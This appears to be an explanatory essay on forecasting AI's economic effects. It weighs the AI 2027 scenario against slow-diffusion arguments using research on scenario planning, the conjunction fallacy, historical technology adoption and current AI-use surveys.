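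The slowdown ending was harder to write. Lifland and his colleagues tried for a while to write a version in which developers needed more than two or three months to make their AI safe and still succeeded, but they couldn't make the politics believable. Their failure is some evidence that such a future is unlikely, but it's hard to say how much, because a handful of writers may simply not have thought of a plausible version.

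A deployment-based forecaster could ask scenario writers to be just as concrete about hospitals and insurance companies. *AI 2027* covers 2027 almost month by month, but its race ending has only one chapter for 2028, when AI transforms the economy. The scenario is therefore least detailed about the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor have the most to say about.

Dates also let people check a scenario, and a later section covers how this one has done. The team want rivals to take the same risk, so they offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. They also offered $100 to anyone who found an error. However, outsiders may be able to check less of a scenario with dates than they expect. In Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), a podcast debate with Narayanan, Kokotajlo said that he too expected 2027 to look much like 2025. In his scenario, the dramatic progress happens inside AI companies, and the economy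 changes in 2028.

Their last reason is that a story can describe something that has never happened. They compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go, and note that the American military still finds it useful to game out a war over Taiwan. This is a good reason not to rely only on past frequencies, but a lack of precedent also makes scenarios harder to write. CFG, a European think tank with its own set of AI scenarios, says that the speed of AI progress and its feedback loops limit the use of historical analogies and complicate long-range scenario planning.

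### Scenarios without odds

Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI before he set up his own group. The practice is much older than AI companies. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) traces it to RAND after the Second World War, where analysts first tried to calculate a nuclear strategy. Their model left out so much that its solution was to send old bombers without bombs to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at RAND, thought planners should invent experience of nuclear war because there was none to learn from, so he wrote scenarios to serve as artificial case histories.

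Businesses later made the method more systematic. Planners often pick two important uncertainties, take the extremes of each, and describe the four worlds that result. An insurer might choose how reliable AI becomes and how strictly courts hold people who use it liable. Its planners would then assume each world had happened and work backwards to explain how.

Pierre Wack made scenario planning famous at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. He found that managers did little with scenarios that only laid out a range of outcomes, so he tried to change their assumptions, above all that oil would stay cheap and plentiful. His team described a sharp rise in the oil price before one happened in 1973. Planners still tell the story of how Shell reacted faster than its rivals, but it concerns one company in one crisis, and much of it comes from the planners themselves.

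Scenario planners in this tradition don't attach probabilities, because they think there are too many possible futures to give odds for. Their stories are meant to challenge people's assumptions. *AI 2027* uses the same form but states predictive accuracy as its goal, which is much more demanding. A Shell manager who rehearsed for an oil shock that never came would have lost only a little time, but if nobody builds a superhuman coder until 2040, *AI 2027* will have been wrong. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) had already warned of the dangers of policymakers using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI.

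### Why detail makes a story convincing

Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable. For any two events A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every future that contains both events contains A. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, and called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

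In their best-known example, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got it right. Some psychologists have replied that people take "bank teller" in such a list to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their ranking makes sense.

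The experiments on forecasts largely avoid this objection, because each person saw only one version. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing a flood that would do so. The first group's average was 2.2% and the second group's was 3.1%, although the first question covered every possible cause. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less.)

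Forecasting professionals made the same mistake. That July the researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14% on average. The other group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the two events together were less likely than the break alone.

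Tversky and Kahneman think the added cause distracts people. People naturally ask how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded Poland. That is quite likely, and they then fail to lower their estimate enough to account for the chance that there is no invasion.

*AI 2027* has many links like this. China steals the leading company's AI, which tightens the race, which makes it harder for the company to slow down. In *Burdensome Details*, a forum essay about the conjunction fallacy, the writer asks an imaginary futurist describing an arms race how he knows that it will be China. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the team behind *AI 2027*, concedes much of this. It warns that writing a future out in detail can lead people to overestimate its likelihood, and that a story doesn't show which of its details matter. Lifland gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would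 develop the particular goals it has in the scenario. But the 1982 experiments used one-sentence scenarios about events that hardly anyone expected, so they don't show how much a long story with its doubts in an appendix shifts people's beliefs about AI.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, found that using several scenarios can also cause problems. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported exercises in which people gave probabilities for the possible futures of countries such as Canada and Japan, before and after thinking through more detailed stories of how each future could come about. The stories led people to give too much probability to too many futures, so that the totals exceeded 100%. The "foxes", flexible thinkers who had forecast better in his main study, were more susceptible than the "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea. Presumably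 people who can easily see how things might turn out differently find more of the stories believable.

For example, suppose an expert gives Quebec a 30% chance of leaving Canada and a 70% chance of staying. She then considers three detailed stories of how it might leave, and gives them 20%, 15% and 15%. The chance of leaving is now 50%, which brings her total to 120%. If she scales everything back to 100%, the chance of leaving is 42%. Because Quebec stayed, this change worsens her Brier score from 0.09 to 0.17.

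The AI Futures Project plans to write many different scenarios so that nobody fixates on one. That should help, but Tetlock's results suggest that readers could end up judging each one a little too likely.

### Ten steps or five routes

Critics can use the conjunction rule to estimate roughly how likely a scenario is. If ten things must happen, and each has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it probably won't happen even though each step is likely. But the result depends heavily on the estimates. At 97% for each step the chance is 74%, so a critic who is slightly too pessimistic about every step can make a likely scenario look unlikely.

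Multiplying the probabilities of steps also applies only to steps that the outcome requires. An American company could still automate its research even if China never steals the AI. An important outcome may also have several routes. If five independent routes lead to strong AGI, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Tversky and Kahneman's paper supports both the objection and this reply. They warned that scenarios make people favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. Readers of *AI 2027* may therefore overestimate the likelihood of the path it describes and underestimate the chance of reaching the same outcome another way.

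But the routes are probably not independent. Suppose all five require AI to become much better at learning from experience, which has a 50% chance, and each then has an independent 20% chance of working. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 34%. If all five would succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10%. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI has to learn from real use, listing more routes through the laboratory doesn't help much, because the same delay applies to all of them.

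A scenario can mislead even if its writer chooses the most likely event at every step. Lifland imagines a world in which something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most likely event would describe three years in which nothing strange happens, although the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events. But critics could have correctly objected that any specific strange event the team added was very unlikely.

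### The inside view and the outside view

Forecasters who multiply steps or count routes start from the details of the case. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the inside view in a 1993 paper, "Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts". A forecaster who takes the outside view ignores most of the details and asks how similar cases turned out.

Their example came from a team Kahneman had been part of, which was designing a school course on decision-making. Everyone on the team estimated that it would take between 18 and 30 months. One member was an expert on developing courses, so Kahneman asked him about comparable teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight. The expert had known about the other teams when he made his own estimate, but hadn't thought to use that knowledge.

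Tetlock built this lesson into his training for forecasters. In a class published by Edge (2015), he said the training gave them simple rules for making a first estimate, especially the use of comparison classes.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, but it uses the outside view as well as the inside view. It estimates how fast superintelligent AI could transform the economy from how fast American factories switched from cars to planes in the Second World War. Kokotajlo told Bankless that the AI might need a third or a fifth of the time. If the wartime change took three years, that means between seven months and a year. Applying the same fivefold speed-up to the 20 to 40 years that factory electrification took to pay off gives four to eight years. Both calculations start from history and make a generous allowance for AI, but their results differ because they use different reference classes.

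Each reference class has arguments in its favor. Wartime factories had a government desperate for planes and willing to pay for them, whereas the owners who adopted electricity had to discover what it was good for. Kokotajlo expects wartime conditions because he thinks fear of China will lead the president to cut regulations and help AI companies build as fast as they can. If that happens, the war is the better comparison. But this expectation comes from the scenario, so the outside view can't independently check the scenario.

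### Turning a story into questions

Scoblic and Tetlock want to combine scenarios with probabilities. They think scenario planners offer a view too broad to act on, while forecasters answer questions too narrow to guide a strategy. Planners would first write several scenarios, and forecasters would then estimate the answers to a cluster of short-term questions about each. For a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, they suggested asking whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. One answer would mean little, but if all the forecasts moved in the same direction, the government could start adjusting before the events happened.

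They prefer short-term questions partly because, they say, even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away. That limit is less certain than it sounds. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) points out that although *Expert Political Judgment* showed forecasts becoming less accurate for more distant events, it had no data directly on whether forecasting beyond three or five years is futile.

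Each question has to pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. Such questions are difficult to write about AI. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their slower scenarios if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. A clairvoyant would need to ask what "substantially" means and what the 50% is a share of.

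Even a clear question is useful only if the answer would distinguish between the scenarios. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast scenario a 20% chance. She thinks a certain event has a 60% chance of happening by December if the scenario is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If it happens, the probability of the scenario becomes:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43

If the event doesn't happen, the probability falls to about 11%. But if she had thought the event equally likely either way, the probability would stay at 20% whether or not it happened.

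The two camps have had trouble finding events that would show which of them is right. In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and others spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term. Asterisk reports that they were surprised to find none. Both sides think AI could outscore human experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so they would learn very little from that about who is right. They said they would keep working together on measures that could show early on which side's future is arriving.

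Others have tried to combine the two in practice. *Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes Foretell, a crowd-forecasting project the centre launched to connect experts' broad predictions to specific questions. More recently, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman set out a method for RAND and Metaculus in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. In this method, planners break each scenario into the forces behind it and the signals that would reveal them, then choose the questions whose answers would be most valuable. They feed the forecasts back into the scenarios and reconsider their assumptions when an answer surprises them.

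There is little evidence that starting from scenarios makes forecasts more accurate. Scoblic and Tetlock report that Tetlock's top forecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. But that result came from a tournament with sharply defined questions, and it doesn't show whether writing scenarios first would have helped. Scoblic and Tetlock report no trial of scenarios and forecasting combined, and neither does the summary of the RAND and Metaculus version.

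Researchers could easily test part of the idea by giving two groups of forecasters the same questions, having one group work through scenarios first, and comparing their Brier scores a year later. Judging by Tetlock's exercises, the scenario group could well do worse unless somebody made them check that their probabilities added up to 100%. A scenario might also suggest an important question that nobody would otherwise have asked, but this experiment couldn't detect that benefit because both groups would answer the same questions.

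## How fast did earlier technologies spread?

Kokotajlo took one of his historical precedents from wartime car factories. Narayanan and Kapoor take theirs from the slow electrification of American industry, citing the economic historian Paul David. Since David wrote, economists have measured the spread of dozens of other technologies, from steamships to 4G phone networks. A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI can choose from many estimates, but they measure different things and range from two years to more than a century.

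### Electric motors in factories

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, wanted to explain why American productivity was growing so slowly while companies filled their offices with computers. He pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have been just as puzzled about electricity. Edison's light bulb was then 21 years old, the same age as Intel's memory chip when David wrote. Yet only 3% of homes had electric lighting, as Pethokoukis (2023) recounts in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machines. The motors' share reached about 25% in 1909, passed half by 1919 and was around 80% in 1929.

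In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineering journals of the time to work out what factory owners were doing in those decades. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

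Factories probably first used electric motors in 1883. At first, most owners kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine. A professor who visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895 found the motors in the basement, near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. Owners gained little from replacing the engine, because fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a factory's products. Even a motor that cut the coal bill by a quarter would have lowered total costs by less than 1%.

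Some owners then divided their machines into groups and gave each group a motor and a short shaft, so they could run one department without turning the shafts in all the others. Finally, they gave each machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts. This required far more motor capacity, because each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load. But owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work, move them easily and run cranes overhead. According to reports from 1901, output rose by 20% to 30% or more, often with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

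David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that owners put off switching to electricity, despite its large advantages, mostly because their old factories still worked. Suppose a new electric building costs $200,000 and would save a mill owner $10,000 a year. That is a 5% return, so she might reasonably keep the old mill until it wore out. If a rival has to build a new mill anyway, and an electric building costs $50,000 more than a steam one, the same saving earns him 20% on the extra money. Power from the electricity companies also did not become much cheaper until the First World War, and it took time to train enough architects and engineers to design the new factories.

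The gains were large when they came. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. However, David and Wright don't credit electricity alone. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages had risen 50% to 70% relative to prices in a decade. Employers responded by hiring more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often. Management was improving too. Devine notes in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* that Henry Ford cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4.

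In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years. That figure combines two delays, the wait for factories to buy electric motors and the wait to benefit from them. For about half of that time hardly any factory machines ran on electricity, so there was little productivity gain to measure. The clearest period of heavy use without much benefit is 1909 to 1919, when the electric share of factory power more than doubled but output per hour rose by only 12%. Output per hour rose by 72% over the next ten years, so the second delay looks closer to one decade than four. Fast adoption of AI would remove the first delay but not the second.

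### The S-shaped curve

When researchers plot the share of people or firms using a new technology over time, they often get a stretched S. Use grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The usual formula for this is the logistic function:

share(*t*) = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

Here *t* is the time in years and e is a constant, about 2.718. *K* is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. *b* sets the speed, and *a* moves the curve earlier or later without changing its shape. Adoption grows fastest when it reaches half the ceiling, which happens at *t* = −*a*/*b*. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/*b* years.

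*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, describes two kinds of explanation for the shape. In one, people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so it spreads like an infection until few non-users are left. In the other, firms differ in size, skills and how much they would gain, and those with the best reasons to adopt the technology do so first.

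Factory electrification fits the curve fairly well. The table compares the share of factory horsepower supplied by electric motors, calculated from figures that Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, compiled, with a logistic curve through the 1899 and 1919 values. The curve has a ceiling of 100% and a *b* of 0.16, so it takes 27 years to go from 10% to 90%. (Devine uses a slightly larger total for all factory power, which makes his share for 1929 78%.)

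| Year | Actual share | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4% | 4% |
| 1904 | 12% | 10% |
| 1909 | 25% | 19% |
| 1914 | 39% | 35% |
| 1919 | 55% | 55% |
| 1925 | 73% | 76% |
| 1929 | 82% | 86% |
| 1939 | 90% | 97% |

But it is easy to fit a curve once the outcome is known. A forecaster in 1900 would have had only the early figures for electricity's share of factory power, about 0.25% in 1889 and 4.5% in 1899. A logistic curve through those two points, with the same ceiling, predicts 47% for 1909 and 94% for 1919. The forecaster would have expected electricity to reach half of factory power about eight years before it did.

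Early figures are even less informative about the ceiling. Suppose 2% of firms use a technology this year and 4% will next year. The curve predicts 7.8% for the year after if the ceiling is 100%, and 7.2% if it is 20%. An ordinary business survey could not reliably detect that difference, even though a 20% ceiling means four-fifths of firms never use the technology.

### Why farmers switched to hybrid corn at different times

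The most famous use of the logistic curve comes from American farming. Hybrid corn, which seed companies produce by crossing selected lines, gives farmers better harvests, but they have to buy new seed every year. Almost all farmers in Iowa had switched to it by the early 1940s, when those in Alabama had barely started. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a separate curve to each state and to many smaller districts. He could then describe the differences between places with three numbers: when adoption started, how fast it went and where it levelled off.

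He found that profit helped to explain all three. Breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each area, so the starting date depended largely on seed companies, which went first to places where many farmers grew a lot of corn close together and where the seed would cost less to develop and sell. The speed and ceiling then depended partly on how much a farmer gained by switching. If hybrid seed raises harvests by 15%, a farmer who gets 40 bushels an acre gains six, while one who gets 15 bushels gains about two and may not recover the cost of the seed.

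The pattern wasn't peculiar to corn. Griliches (1960) found similar S-shaped curves for combines, corn pickers and other farm machines.

His ceilings held up less well. When the economist Robert Dixon reexamined the data in 1980, using more years of data, he found that farmers in many states had passed the levels at which Griliches expected them to stop. Griliches later described hybrid corn's improving yields and falling price as major forces behind its spread. Both would have made the seed worth buying on land where it hadn't been before. AI has also been getting better and cheaper at any given task, so a ceiling estimated from today's products is probably too low.

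Griliches's approach also suggests looking at suppliers and users separately. AI companies have the most reason to adapt their products first for occupations with many well-paid workers, such as programming. Workers in a small trade may wait years for a good product even if they would pay for one, and in a survey they would appear as people who don't use AI.

### How long technologies take to arrive

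Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

Comin and Hobijn estimate when a technology first arrived in a country by working backwards from how its use later grew. If two countries follow the same growth curve but one starts 20 years later, that country's adoption lag is 20 years longer. The lag ends when use begins, so it doesn't include the time a technology takes to become common or to change how people work.

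Fink and colleagues extended this research to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The averages for individual technologies vary enormously:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
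| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 |

In rich countries, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption fell by about 0.7% for each year later the technology was invented, which halves the lag over a century. Poorer countries started with longer lags, but their lags fell faster.

But the trend towards faster adoption is partly an artifact of the data. The figures for 4G end in 2023, 14 years after its introduction, so they can't include a 40-year lag, and a technology from 2009 that will take until 2049 to spread isn't on the list at all. This cutoff can't explain the whole trend, because lags also fell among technologies invented before 1990, most of which had plenty of time to spread. It matters more for the very short recent lags. The steep fall after 1990 comes entirely from three generations of mobile network, for which Fink and colleagues counted everyone covered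 by a network, whether or not they used it. The same measure would count everyone with an internet connection as a ChatGPT adopter from the day OpenAI released it.

The lags also depend on what counts as the invention. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although people were driving them in the 1890s. AI is harder to date. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017, so the 41-year average would bring it to a typical country in 2058. The trend for rich countries gives a lag of about ten years and an arrival in 2027. If we count from the perceptron, a neural network from 1958, the 41-year average gives 1999. None of these dates helps much, because people in most countries can already use AI. Adoption lags don't measure what happens after a technology arrives, which is the open question.

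Some research measures how intensively countries use technologies. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling behind in how widely they ended up using them. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) also found that technologies no longer appear to spread along a logistic curve once intensity of use is taken into account. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that 90% of firms will have AI by 2030 and still be badly wrong about how many hours their staff use it.

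### Why productivity can look worse before it looks better

When owners rebuilt their factories around motors, statisticians could count the new buildings, but they have more trouble measuring the effort of retraining staff or redesigning a process. "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, works out the consequences of this measurement problem.

For example, suppose an insurer has 100 employees who settle 100 claims a day. It assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning the process around AI. The others settle 90 claims a day, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The new process is valuable, but the accounts don't count the work of developing it as output. The next year the ten return to their old jobs, and with the new process the staff settle 115 claims a day. Measured productivity rises by 28%. This overstates the improvement, since the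 company is only 15% more productive than when it started, and some of that is a return on the ten employees' year of work. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated the size of this effect for computers. After adjusting for hidden investment connected with hardware and software, they found that the level of American productivity was 15.9% above the official measure at the end of 2017. The estimate relies on stock prices, because investors may value a reorganised company more highly even if its accounts don't show why. But investors can be wrong, so the estimate is much less reliable than a count of horsepower.

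The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI over weak productivity figures, but weak figures don't show that a boom is coming either. The insurer's first year would look the same if its new process turned out to be useless. David (2000) made this point about his own theory in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. He expected computers to raise productivity eventually, but warned that the gains from a new technology aren't assured and that companies can waste a great deal on approaches they later abandon.

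American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, a few years after David's original paper compared computers with electricity, which made him look prescient. Growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, after only about a decade. The comparison was more useful for predicting that gains would come than for predicting how long the faster growth would last.

### What people actually use

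In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the British historian David Edgerton argues that most histories of technology are histories of invention. He says they describe each technology when it was new, then move on to the next one just as large numbers of people start using the first. A history of what people used would cover bicycles, corrugated iron and repair work in much more detail.

Some of his best examples come from war. The V-2 rocket is a landmark in histories of technology, but by his account more people died making it than died in its attacks. The German army, which people remember for its tanks, invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with at least 600,000 horses.

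His approach corrects two mistakes that matter for forecasting. One is assuming that a new technology quickly replaces the old one. A former employee of a Maine shoe factory told Devine that it was still turning its overhead shafts with an electric motor in 1962. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

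The other mistake is to treat everything a technology does as a gain from having it. Edgerton asks what people would have used instead. The economic historian Robert Fogel asked this about American railways and estimated that without them national output in 1890 would have been only a few per cent lower, because canals and wagons could have carried most of the freight. Likewise, an AI system that answers a million customer questions hasn't changed much if a search page would have answered them nearly as well.

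Counting how often people use a technology can also mislead forecasters, because it misses the influence of technologies that are rarely used. Armies have used nuclear weapons in only two attacks, both in 1945, but governments have planned around them ever since.

### What carries over to AI

Economists have mostly studied technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues chose major ones that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Their data don't include supersonic passenger planes, which airlines flew from 1976 to 2003 and then gave up. So the record can suggest how long AI might take to spread if it becomes a major technology, but not how likely it is to become one. This matters less for AI than it did a few years ago, since so many people already use it, though particular products such as AI tutors could still fail.

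Even among technologies that succeeded, the average lag is a poor guide. In the full set of estimates by Fink and colleagues, a tenth of the lags are seven years or less and a tenth are 81 years or more. Differences between technologies account for about twice as much of the variation as differences between countries, so the choice of technology to compare with AI matters a great deal.

One of the main reasons electricity spread slowly was that factory owners had to buy motors and often put up new buildings. This applies only weakly to AI, because an office can run it on the computers it already has. Many early factories also had to generate their own electricity. As late as 1909, factories generated the power for nearly two-thirds of their motor capacity, and by 1929 this had fallen to about a third. AI users have been able to rent the technology from large suppliers from the start. The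 suppliers need enormous data centres, but each centre serves many customers.

Earlier technologies are a much better guide to how long people will need to work out new ways of doing their jobs with AI. A company that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures resembles the mill with a motor in the basement, and may gain about as little. To gain more, it has to decide which steps to drop, who checks the results and what staff do with the time they save. AI might help with this too, but none of the technologies in these studies could help people reorganise around it, so the studies don't show how much difference that would make.

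National averages can hide rapid change in particular industries. In 1889, printers and publishers had more than a quarter of all the electric motor capacity in American manufacturing, because they needed clean, steady and easily controlled power. Suppose AI takes over all the work in an industry with 5% of a country's jobs, and 2% of the work in every other industry. It would then have taken over about 7% of the work nationally. An economist could correctly call that slow, even though everyone in that one industry has had to find a new job. New companies could also adopt AI faster than average because, like the mill owner's rival who had to build anyway, they have no old procedures to protect. A forecaster who surveys only established firms may therefore notice the change late.

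This record justifies a starting estimate that AI will have changed office work moderately by 2030, with a wide range around that estimate. The forecaster should then adjust for whether companies are redesigning jobs or just buying licences, and for how much each kind of user stands to gain. If she has a few years of adoption figures, she can extend the curve by a year or two, but she shouldn't trust its estimate of where adoption will level off.

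The historical record is least useful for judging whether a technology could break the pattern, the possibility that most worries people who forecast from far-reaching scenarios. None of the 31 technologies transformed the economy within five years of its invention. A standard rule estimates the chance of something that hasn't happened in *n* trials as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), which here gives 1/33, or 3%. But the rule assumes that AI is the same kind of technology as the other 31, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues would reject.

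## How fast is AI spreading, and what is it used for?

Several surveys now track AI's spread directly, so forecasters don't have to infer its pace from earlier technologies such as factory motors or hybrid corn. But the surveys' results differ widely. Census Bureau figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that 24.6% of American businesses used AI in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. A month earlier, according to an index described in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for AI, about twice the Census Bureau's share for use.

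The results differ because the Census Bureau samples businesses of every kind, while the index covers customers of Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and spending software. Many arguments about how fast AI is spreading start when two people measure different things and call both "adoption".

### Access, use, hours and tasks

Suppose an accounting firm buys chatbot licences for all ten of its employees, at a price that doesn't depend on how much they use them. Six employees use the chatbot in a given month, so access is 100% and use is 60%. Together they spend 20 of the firm's 400 weekly hours on it, or 5%. Of the firm's 40 tasks, writing to clients is the only one for which most of the staff use the chatbot, so by that measure AI has reached 2.5% of the tasks.

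The national figures look fairly similar. According to the trade publication TechInformed, an Atlanta Fed survey estimated that 78% of the American labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. This figure comes closest to measuring access, although a firm can adopt AI without giving it to all its workers.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* is the best source on how many Americans use AI and for how many hours. It reports a survey that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run since 2024. In August 2026, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for some purpose, and 40.5% of employed people used it for work. Workers as a whole, including those who didn't use it, spent 5.3% of their work hours using it. If the people who use AI at work have about the same hours as other workers, they use it for about 13% of their work time, or five hours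 in a 40-hour week.

Growth in these shares has slowed. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put overall use in 2025 at 54.6%, ten points higher than a year before. The next rise was only about six points. Use at work was 41% in November 2025 and, according to Computertrends' *Generativní AI zasáhla většinu profesí. Ale málokdo využívá její plný potenciál*, 45% in May 2026, but by August it had fallen back to its November level. One low reading may be noise, but these figures don't show rapid growth in use at work.

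Figures for tasks are lower still. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their tasks they used AI for, and in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* they call the result "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's summary of the paper (2026). But the tasks for which at least half of the people doing them use AI make up less than 3% of the total. People with nearly identical work often differ in whether they use AI at all. These shares alone don't show whether AI has a lot of room to spread without getting any better, or whether many people have tried it and decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

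### Who answers the survey

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Some of those workers were presumably using free chatbots that their employers hadn't approved.

Every firm has equal weight in the 18% figure. If nine shops have four employees each, an insurer has 364, and only the insurer uses AI, 10% of the firms use AI but 91% of the employees work for a firm that does. When the Census researchers weighted firms by employment, the figure rose to 32%.

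That is still far below the Atlanta Fed's 78%, which also counts workers, so weighting explains only part of the gap. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) compared the main American surveys. According to TechInformed, their reasons for the differences include the wording of the questions, how much use counts as using AI, and respondents' wish to give the answer that sounds good. Surveys of executives tend to produce high numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

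Estimates of AI use differ even between surveys of workers. In Census Bureau data reported in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*, about 55% of workers said they used AI on the job, compared with 40.5% in the Harvard tracker. The tracker covers only generative AI, which may explain some of the difference.

### A survey that keeps changing its question

Forecasters quote the Census Bureau's business survey more than any other because it is large, frequent and nationally representative. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through 1.2 million so that each answers every 12 weeks.

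Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. An insurer whose staff used a chatbot only to write emails could correctly answer no. The resulting figures made AI use appear to have stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used them to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at the largest companies.

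On 17 November 2025 the Bureau started asking about AI in "any of its business functions". Among companies with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes in September, before the change, and about 30% said yes in February, under the new wording. The share has since risen to about 41%, so any real decline in 2025 didn't last.

Combining the series from the old and new survey questions produces a forecast that is far too high. About 9% of businesses used AI at the end of June 2025 under the old question, and 17.3% used it in mid-November under the new one. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 50% in early September 2026, but the actual figure that month was 23.8%.

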